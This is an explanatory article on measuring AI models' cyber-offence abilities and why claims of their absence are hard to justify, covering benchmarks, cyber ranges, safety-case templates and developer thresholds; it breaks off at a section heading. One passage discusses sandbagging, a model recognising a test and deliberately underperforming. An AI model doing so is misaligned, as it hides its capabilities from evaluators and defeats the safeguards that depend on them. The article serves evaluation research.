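# Bounding AI models' dangerous cyber capabilities and proving their absence

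## Why absence is harder to show than presence

An AI model's cyber capabilities are its abilities to find and exploit weaknesses in software and computer networks. Maintainers can use a model to find flaws in a program and repair them, but attackers can use the same model to break in. Developers and governments therefore try to measure these abilities before a model reaches the public. Showing that a model has one of them is fairly simple, since evaluators can give it a task and watch it succeed. Showing that a model lacks one is much harder, yet decisions about whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, often depend on such a claim.

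### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, attacking a network

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owner does not allow. Suppose a town library's website asks for a card number and displays that reader's loans, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the person asking is the cardholder. That omission is a vulnerability. An exploit is a working input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and here it is somebody else's card number. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about and for which no fix exists.

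Anyone who finds the library's flaw can exploit it with no further work. In a web browser or an operating system, exploiting a flaw can take much more work than finding it. A tester may discover an input that crashes a browser and still need weeks to make the browser run commands of the tester's choosing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes separate sets of tasks for discovering vulnerabilities and exploiting them. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, covers only exploitation. It gives the model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets with each, from reproducing a crash up to arbitrary code execution, which is the ability to run any commands the attacker chooses.

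To attack a whole network, intruders must also move from machine to machine, keep track of what they find on each one, and recover when a route is blocked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these skills separately from narrow technical ones in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

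The three abilities do not improve together. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. A claim that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities therefore has to name the ability and the kind of target before anyone can check it.

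### The tools of the subject

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. On its own it cannot open a file or connect to another computer. It works as an agent when other software, called the agent scaffold, lets it act on what it writes. The scaffold runs the model's commands, feeds back the results, stores notes and gives the model its next turn. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, defines an agent as an AI that can plan, adapt over multi-step tasks and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. Evaluators set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. The budget on The Last Ones is 100 million tokens.

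Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance on a task through tools, prompts, budget or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, which causes much of the difficulty in showing that a model lacks a capability.

When a model finds no flaws in a piece of software, fuzzing and formal verification help evaluators judge whether there were any to find. Both techniques are older than language models, and both examine the software under attack. Fuzzing automatically runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer aimed at the library's website would try millions of card numbers and would probably miss the flaw, because the site does not crash when it displays a stranger's loans. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program meets a written specification. If the library's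 specification required that only the cardholder can see the loans, nobody could complete the proof until the programmer fixed the flaw. If the specification omitted that requirement, the proof could succeed with the flaw still in place.

### One success against all possible failures

When a model completes a task, evaluators know that it is at least that capable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls such a result a lower bound, and argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds but not upper ones.

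The reason is partly one of logic. Let a setup *s* be everything that evaluators or attackers can vary: the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget, any further training. The claim of ability is then

*there is at least one s with which the model succeeds,*

and the claim of inability is

*for every s, the model does not succeed.*

One success can show that a model has a capability, without any statistical argument. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra found and used two zero-days while OpenAI was testing it on recent V8 vulnerabilities. But no number of failures can show that a model lacks a capability, because evaluators try only dozens of setups, perhaps hundreds. The untested setups include prompts nobody has thought of and scaffolds that somebody will write next year.

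Even successes need careful interpretation. A model's training data may have included the answer, which is why OpenAI built that newer set of problems after Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model may perform better or worse on real targets than on a test. These doubts concern how much a success shows about a model's wider ability, and there are more reasons to doubt that a failure shows inability.

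Chance is one reason a capable model may fail a test. Language models do not act identically each time, so a model may fail one attempt and succeed at the next. Suppose its true success rate on a cyber range is one in ten. Ten independent attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and the evaluators would record no successes.

A model may also score low because of the test setup. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, flaws in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model into a different scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The original 5% had understated what the model could do by a factor of twenty. This is an old model and an extreme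 case, and Barnett and Thiergart think that newer models, trained to work as agents, may depend less on scaffolds, though they call that prediction very uncertain.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly at it, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves within its formal framework that an examinee can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so a test of behaviour gives no upper bound unless the examinee cooperates. In that framework, pressing the examinee harder does not help, but changing the evaluator can. The proof does not show how often such concealment happens. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely in the models of that time, and less of a concern when the risk is human misuse. Still, inferring inability from behaviour alone requires assuming that the model was trying.

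Occasionally a model's design shows, without any tests, that it lacks a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives what it calls a trivial example: the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early text model, are enough to conclude that it cannot process audio. This kind of argument doesn't work for hacking, because vulnerabilities are in code, and any model that reads and writes code has the right kind of input and output.

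*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports nearly the opposite view of this asymmetry from the researcher Luca Righetti. He argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes need not be dangerous, since answering questions about biology is far from building a weapon. His reasoning is plausible if the test is easier than the real attack and requires skills that the attack also needs, because a model that cannot pass the test should then not manage the attack. But the inference holds only if the evaluators got the model's best performance, and Barnett and Thiergart object that no principled method exists to tell whether they did.

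The problem is easier where the danger is human misuse, because evaluators only need to do better than the attackers, not search every possible setup. Attackers have limited time and skill, while evaluators can have real advantages, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or permission to train it further on the task. If evaluators still fail, an attacker with less to work with will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can outdo attackers in principle, but doubt that evaluations at the time they wrote did so, especially against states. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts the objection and recommends treating results as lower bounds and leaving a conservative margin above them.

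Evaluators cannot show that no one can get a model to carry out a dangerous cyber task, but they may be able to defend a more modest claim, called an upper bound. An upper bound is a level that they argue the model's capability does not exceed, under stated conditions and with stated confidence. The conditions would include who is trying, with what resources, against which targets and until when.

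### Four negative statements

Developers and evaluators publish several kinds of negative statement about a model's cyber abilities, and readers easily take one for another.

A failed test records what a model did under particular conditions, and the model may still succeed later or under different ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges in its FrontierCyber suite and none of the Elite ones, the top tier. That result covers only the software, scaffold and budget that Irregular used. The think tank CSIS warns in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise.

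The claim that a model is below a capability threshold is a judgement. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention. Evaluators cannot safely test this on real power grids, so they use proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this method. Concluding from a poor score that a model is below the threshold means assuming that the proxy tracks the real ability and that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities well. A model below one threshold can also still meet a lower one. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical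 but at High, which requires safeguards of its own.

"We cannot rule it out" describes the evaluators' evidence and leaves open what the model can do. OpenAI wrote this of Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, some weeks before it rated the model Critical. Taken literally, this is true of nearly any capable model, since nobody can test every setup. The statement is informative because it means that the remaining doubt exceeds what the developer has decided to accept. It can also have heavier consequences than a firm-sounding test result. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra wherever its security controls fell short of the new requirements.

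The claim that a model is "no better than models already available" can be true of a very dangerous model, because it addresses only marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. Whether it is true depends on which models count as available. AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well below the leading American models and above GLM-5.2, which in June had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it). The two institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. An attacker looking for a model that would not refuse could therefore gain something from Kimi K3, even though it was "below the frontier".

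### Who makes the claims, and what hangs on them

Most of these statements come from developers describing their own models. Government bodies such as AISI and CAISI also make them, as do private evaluators such as Irregular. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it. For a model that reaches Critical, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A developer that wrongly claims a capability is absent will apply such safeguards late or not at all. If the model is open-weight, the developer also cannot undo the mistake, because it cannot recall the copies. Commercial pressure makes this mistake more likely. Goemans and colleagues note that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on. AISI has said that evaluations cannot currently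 certify a system as safe.

In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* expected arguments from inability to become less central once models began to cross dangerous thresholds. By December 2026, this has happened for the strongest models. Astra has found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two Astra models have solved Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it had built. Claims of absence now concern weaker models, open-weight models, and targets harder than those the strongest models have already succeeded against.

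## How a claim of inability is stated and argued

Evaluators can't test the claim "this model is not dangerous" until they specify who is using the model, what that person is attacking, how much of the work the person does, and how much harm counts as dangerous. Suppose a model can find a missing security check on a library's website but can't make progress against a hospital's well-kept network. A security professional would gain almost nothing from it, because she would have spotted the library's flaw herself. A teenager with no training might gain a good deal, but only against websites as poorly secured as the library's.

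Each of these changes the test. The actor determines the baseline, which is what such a person could do without the model, given the same money and time. The target determines which software the model faces. The level of human help determines whether someone works with the agent throughout or only starts it. Evaluators also need to specify a level of harm, because reading a stranger's loans and shutting down a town's water supply are both successful attacks.

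### The thresholds developers have set

OpenAI defined its High and Critical thresholds in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can work "without human intervention" to find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has given it only a broad goal. OpenAI was still using both Critical conditions when it assessed Astra on 7 August 2026. Eleven days later it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI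 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Either condition is enough to put a model at Critical. Anyone who claims that a model is below Critical therefore has to argue both that it cannot develop such exploits and that it cannot carry out such attacks.

Several of OpenAI's terms leave room for judgement. "Many" is not given a number, so a model that broke three well-protected systems and failed on twenty could be judged above or below the threshold. "Hardened" means strengthened against attack, but does not specify how much. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes in its report on cyber risk that there is little agreement on what counts as security best practice. "Without human intervention" could exclude any help at all, or it could allow a person to choose the target, install the tools and restart the agent when it gets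 stuck. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it worded this condition as "without a person guiding each step", which is much looser. Read literally, "of all severity levels" would exempt a model that found only the most serious flaws. A developer can use this latitude to delay expensive safeguards or to adopt them early, and an outsider would struggle to show that either decision broke the rules.

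Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. It has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it gives attackers enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much the model improves what people can do, compared with a world without generative AI. A model can therefore still reach the threshold when a competitor's is as good, although Google considers what rival models offer when it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

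The Forum's comparison of company thresholds lists Anthropic's as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Examples include discovering new chains of zero-day exploits and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Applying this threshold is mostly a matter of judging what counts as "significantly". The Forum also reproduces Amazon's and Meta's thresholds, which are more specific in places.

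| Threshold | Actor | Target | Human help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (exploits) | No particular actor | Many hardened critical systems | None | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical (attacks) | No particular actor | Hardened targets | A broad goal | Same as above |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | No particular actor | No particular target | The model assists people | "Severe scale" |
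| Anthropic | No particular actor | No particular target | Assistance or automation | "Destructive" attacks |
| Amazon | Someone with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking | No particular target | The model automates the work on new, high-value vulnerabilities | No stated level |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | No particular actor | A fully patched corporate network | None | Compromise of the network |

The level of harm listed for OpenAI comes from its framework's general definition of "severe harm", and the other entries come from the thresholds themselves. None of the six fills every column, so evaluators have to supply the missing entries before they can test.

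Vague thresholds are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only the written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do, and Google has since revised its framework.

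### From the main claim down to a test score

Goemans and colleagues offer a template that shows how a developer might fill in those blanks. It is for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways already write safety cases. Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument because it is the simplest kind. In it, the developer argues that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards in place.

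Two moves take the argument from a broad claim to something testable. One is to split a claim into parts, which works only if the parts cover everything. The other is to replace a claim about the real world with a claim about a test, which works only if the test is close enough to the real world. One branch of the template runs like this:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
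2. It cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water or health systems.
3. It cannot raise that person to an apprentice's score on two sets of proxy tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
4. It cannot do so in any of the settings the evaluators chose, for example as an agent that works automatically while a person gives it hints.
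5. In that setting, the score stayed below the apprentice's.

The non-expert here is someone like a data analyst, who has technical skill but little knowledge of security. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks. Only line 5 is an observation, and each step from there up to line 1 depends on further assumptions.

The argument splits twice between the main claim and line 2. Goemans and colleagues first divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques already in circulation, and novel ones, which nobody has seen yet. They argue inability only for conventional attacks, because evaluators may not foresee novel attacks well enough to test for them. For novel attacks, the developer instead commits to monitoring how people use the model, revising the safety case when something new appears, and taking the model offline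 in an emergency. They concede that harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. The main claim therefore depends partly on the developer's ability to react, even though the overall argument is called an inability argument.

The developer then divides conventional attacks into risk models, each of which combines an actor, a kind of attack and a target. The template has seven tiers of actor, from a novice with no technical skills to a state that can spend up to a billion dollars on one operation. Developers need not test every combination, but they should at least test the easiest, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That reasoning assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. Kimi K3 gives reason to doubt this, because it completed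 a 32-step network attack but did not get full control of V8 in any of the ExploitBench tasks. A model could also save an expert weeks while being useless to a beginner. The list of risk models may also be incomplete because governments keep some attack methods secret, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities on this.

Between lines 2 and 3, a test replaces the real attack. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a target system, so a computer can mark the result. Failing them has to imply failing against a real power company. The pass mark also has to be right, and to set it evaluators need to know how real non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search. Suppose, with invented figures, that non-experts solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices 30%. If non-experts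 with the model solve 18%, the claim still holds, although the model has nearly doubled their score. In the template, "cannot uplift" means that the model cannot lift a person into the next tier, though it can still help considerably within a tier.

The step from line 3 to line 4 requires test settings that cover the ways an attacker would use the model. In an experiment with human volunteers, they work through the tasks while chatting with the model. But an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model, and the agent might do better than the attacker could by chatting. Evaluators therefore have to test the model as an agent separately.

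Line 4 follows from line 5 only if the evaluators ran the test correctly and tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, and the model did not deliberately underperform. How much effort is enough depends on the actor. Modest effort may be enough for a novice. For a state, Goemans and colleagues ask for the best known methods, and even those may fall short because a state could train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities. They want evaluators to document this work and independent reviewers to read the records of individual runs.

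The template also includes claims that a list is complete, some of which are assumptions with no supporting evidence. One is that weak effort and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability. That looks doubtful unless too few attempts count as weak effort, because a capable model can also fail a handful of attempts by chance.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has weaknesses and does not guarantee safety. Volunteers in an experiment lack a criminal's motives and constraints, and without reliable data on human uplift the argument is less credible. The template measures whether attackers become more skilled, but not whether they can attack more often or on a larger scale. It also treats every claim as true or false, although a developer would have some degree of confidence in each. If each of the four steps in the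 branch above had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. If a step failed, the developer would no longer have an argument that the model is safe, though the failure would not make the model dangerous. The authors worry most about completeness, which they call perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind, and they leave open how many evaluation setups are enough.

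These difficulties remained in 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Deriving tests from what an attack costs

The template leaves developers to choose the proxy tasks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes choosing them by first identifying which phases of an attack are expensive. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and costs like that have kept sophisticated attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. A model that makes an expensive phase cheap could therefore change who attacks and how often, while one that speeds up an already cheap phase matters much less.

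Rodriguez and colleagues used a standard division of an attack into seven phases: scouting the target, preparing the malicious software, delivering it, exploiting a vulnerability, installing a foothold, controlling the machine remotely, and carrying out the attack's goal. To keep the work close to real attacks, they examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. From these they picked seven representative kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then looked for the phases that required the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers, using detailed records from the security firm Mandiant and experts' estimates for historical cases. They call such estimates of the demands on attackers subjective and dependent on context.

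Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 challenges from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs. Because the challenges were unpublished, a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including both trivial challenges, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about avoiding detection, 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations on a generic approach. The researchers judged that it lacked the skills to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities".

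That result is from March 2025 and is now out of date, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical eighteen months later. It was narrow even then, because the model could issue only 30 commands per challenge. The breakdown by skill is the more lasting contribution. An overall score of 22% would have hidden that the model was much better at staying unnoticed than at breaking in, and evaluators who used only exploitation tasks would have missed its strongest area. The approach also covers a risk that Goemans and colleagues leave out, which is that a model can do great damage by making an ordinary attack ten times cheaper, without raising any attacker to a higher tier of skill. Its weak point is the step from scores to costs. Solving an evasion puzzle suggests that evasion may get cheaper for attackers, but the solve rate alone does not show by how much.

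### Which assumptions a test can check

Both methods depend on premises that the test results cannot supply. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three for models that already exist:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

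Experiments can count against these premises but cannot prove them. The second premise is false if someone can carry out a realistic attack on a cyber range yet fails the proxy task, because success at the proxy is then not necessary for the attack. If evaluators look for such a person and find none, another route to the same harm may still exist. Similarly, for the third premise, if a new scaffold raises the score, the earlier effort was inadequate, but if it does not, some untried method still might. Evaluators can directly measure how human beginners and professionals score and check whether a run contained errors. Goemans and colleagues also suggest testing how well people can forecast a model's results under untried conditions, which would give some idea of how far a result carries over.

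It is hardest to test whether the list of harms is complete, because an overlooked danger stays hidden until somebody exploits it. Developers have to use expert review and past incidents to argue that the list is complete.

In their other 2024 paper, Barnett and Thiergart raise a problem for evaluators who break an attack into component skills and test each one. Language models can learn a skill in the middle of a task from the material they are reading, so a model that narrowly fails every component test might still succeed at the whole attack.

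They think that developers may be able to justify all three premises when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators then only have to outdo human attackers. Misuse here includes an agent that a criminal launches and leaves to work alone. They see no clear way to justify the premises for an AI system that pursues harmful goals of its own. Such a system might notice routes that no human would, or use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out. Goemans and colleagues limit their template to human attackers.

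Even for misuse, the inability argument depends on the developer's computer security. If somebody steals the model's parameters, the evaluators are no longer the only ones who can retrain it, and the argument loses much of its support even though the model has not changed. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model from the start, so its evaluators would have to outdo them by skill and effort alone.

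Developers also want a claim of inability to stay true for a while, since they cannot run a full assessment after every change to a model. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its real ones, so that a warning comes before a model reaches a real threshold between assessments. This works only if weaker warning abilities appear before the dangerous ones, and early enough for someone to act. *Declare and Justify* lists seven premises behind forecasts of this kind. Three extend the premises about harms, proxy tasks and elicitation to future models and their warning abilities. The other four are that the warning abilities are necessary for the dangerous ones, that a large enough gap in training separates the two, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate.

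Barnett and Thiergart think that tracking the inputs may be feasible if developers report honestly. Forecasts are testable in principle, because anyone can compare a prediction with the next model, but in 2024 forecasters had no track record. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no method that could establish whether the warning abilities are necessary or how large the gap is. Google's answer is to test more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, when progress is fast. It may also reset an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the real threshold. That may be reasonable in a given case, but the judgement relies on the same kind of evidence as the alarm it overrides.

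Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop. They say that several of the assumptions about future models cannot currently be justified. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore have to halt frontier development.

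## Choosing tests on which a failure means something

Every inability argument depends on a test the model failed. The failure is weak evidence unless the task was possible and no harder than the attack it stands in for. Evaluators can choose from four broad kinds of test: puzzles, exploits for known flaws, simulated networks, and current commercial software. Tests later in this list are closer to a real attack, but it is harder to know whether anyone could pass them.

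### Two ways a zero misleads

Some tasks are impossible, for example because the target program crashed before the model reached it, the automatic marker rejects correct answers, or the software has no flaw that leads to the goal. Every model scores zero on such a task, however capable it is. Medical laboratories guard against a similar problem by adding a sample to each batch that they know contains the virus they are testing for. If that sample comes back negative, something is wrong with the batch. The equivalent in a cyber evaluation is a positive control, a solver known to succeed at the test.

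Some positive controls show more than others. Replaying a written solution that the marker accepts shows that an answer exists. If a human expert finds the answer unaided, that shows someone can find it, though perhaps only with tools or time that the model didn't have. The most useful control is another model that succeeds with the same scaffold, tools and budget, because then the two runs differ only in the model. Irregular also sets what it calls Strawman challenges, which check that a model can follow simple instructions. Passing these shows that the model can run commands and reach the target, but it doesn't show that the harder tasks have solutions.

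Other tasks are possible but harder than the harm the evaluators are worried about. A model that fails to take over a fully updated browser might still be able to read strangers' loan records on the library's website, so its failure wouldn't be evidence that the library is safe.

This pushes evaluators towards easy tests, which the strongest models have already passed. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. It can still support a claim about a weaker model, and a weak model's failure on an easy test with many known solvers is about as informative as a failure can be. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* similarly notes that saturated tests remain useful for comparing smaller models but are poor at measuring the upper limit of what the best models can do.

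The consultancy Booz Allen ran into both problems with two of its tests. In the easy one, a model looks for planted flaws in a small part of a program, and in the difficult one, it looks for new flaws in a large part. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that all the models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, and that all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine one in a large production library. Since none of the nine succeeded, none could serve as a positive control for the others. The tests also differ in both the amount of code and whether the flaw was planted, so the scores do not show which difference made the models fail. An attacker who cannot find a new flaw in a large library also still has easier targets.

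### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Cybench is a widely used set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles from four hacking competitions. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* explains that Cybench rates each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to 25 hours. These times also serve as positive controls because they show that people solved every puzzle, although the teams did not work under the limits that evaluators set for a model.

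A model that fails easy puzzles would probably struggle with a real attack, because the puzzles use small pieces of software that are guaranteed to contain a flaw. Failing a hard puzzle is less informative, because the model could have missed a contrived trick that it would never need against a real company. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* calls competition challenges "often unrealistic". Passing also has limited meaning, since most puzzles test one skill at a time.

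By 2026, failures of either kind had become rare among the best models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. On Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 narrow tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once and averaged 100% on those about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The exception was evasion, or avoiding detection, where Astra averaged 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. A developer might still argue that a model is weak at evasion, but only after checking that the tasks it keeps failing can be solved.

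Other tests have followed the same course. The best scores on CyberGym, a benchmark built from vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, rose from about 20% at launch to claimed scores above 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thinks such benchmarks test only the "bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. If he is right, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Failing them is still evidence that a model is weak, because a model that lacks the fundamentals is unlikely to manage anything harder.

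### Exploits for known flaws

ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both from May 2026, test whether a model can turn flaws from real software into working exploits. The model doesn't have to find the flaws, so the results can support claims only about exploitation.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, starting with running the faulty code, and a program checks each one automatically. The model receives a description of the flaw and the maintainers' fix, and has 300 turns. A pass-or-fail test would give the same zero to a model that never reached the faulty code and to one that stopped just short of full control. With 16 grades, evaluators can see where the model got stuck, and if it never ran the faulty code, they have a reason to check the setup.

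Eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code in V8 and routinely triggered crashes. Only GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, on one flaw, and only in OpenAI's own scaffold. On those results alone, the 300-turn limit might have been too low for any model. Lee and Brumley also tested Mythos Preview, which was not public. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws under the same limits, which made it a positive control for those 18. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on this benchmark, its score of zero was also informative because other models had succeeded on about half of the same tasks.

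A model that fails ExploitBench even when shown the fix would probably also fail to find and exploit an unknown flaw in V8, because that takes more work. This isn't certain, since a model free to choose its own flaw might find an easier one. The inference also doesn't extend to software that is easier to attack. V8 is one of the best-defended programs in wide use, so a model could fail all 41 tasks and still be a danger to a small business.

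*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is larger and covers more kinds of software. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, the model starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to build an exploit. With standard defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120.

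Mythos Preview's failures on the other 741 tasks are hard to interpret because some of those tasks may be impossible. Wang and colleagues describe known working exploits only for the kernel flaws that came from kernelCTF, a Google programme. The remaining tasks begin with an input that triggers a flaw, and not every such flaw can be exploited. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a later ExploitGym score of 42.4% for that model. If that covers all 898 tasks under the same conditions, Astra solved about 380, so more than 200 of the tasks that Mythos Preview failed were possible. It is not yet known whether all the tasks that Astra failed are possible too.

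ExploitGym's scoring rules also make its failures harder to use as evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Another AI agent reviews each apparent success and rejects it if the model got in through a different, easier flaw. That makes sense for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but an attacker could use either one. Some models may also have stopped before they reached the limit of their abilities. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15, but Opus 4.7 worked for an average of only 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. Its low score does not show what it could have done if it had used the full two hours.

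### When the training data contain the answers

The flaws in these two benchmarks are public, and so are many of the fixes and explanations. A model's training data may include them, which evaluators call contamination. If so, its score reflects both skill and memory.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a version of ExploitBench that MindFort, a security company, describes as 20 flaws across 13 releases of Chrome. The original benchmark had 41 tasks, so that score does not establish that all of them are solvable. According to noze, Astra's score fell to 39.0% on OpenAI's newer set, which used flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have remembered some of the older flaws, which would explain part of the drop. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

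Contamination does fairly little to weaken a claim that a model lacks a capability, because it raises scores. If a model fails a task whose answer may have been in its training data, that is stronger evidence of inability than the same failure on a fresh task. If it passes from memory, evaluators may overrate it and the developer may apply unnecessary safeguards, which wastes resources but errs on the side of caution.

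Contamination distorts comparisons between models more. Suppose two models can each solve 10 of 40 tasks by skill, and one has also memorised solutions to 10 others. That model will score 20 and look twice as capable as the other. If a developer argues that a new model is weaker than one already available, and the older model's score is inflated in this way, the new model will look safer than it is. A contaminated model is also a poor positive control. Its success shows that a task can be solved, but another model that fails without having seen the solution may be no less skilled.

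Evaluators can reduce the problem in several ways. Wang and colleagues have their reviewing agent reject attempts that reproduce a known public exploit. OpenAI used recent flaws. Irregular goes further with FrontierCyber, where many challenges use current software whose flaws nobody has published.

### The Last Ones

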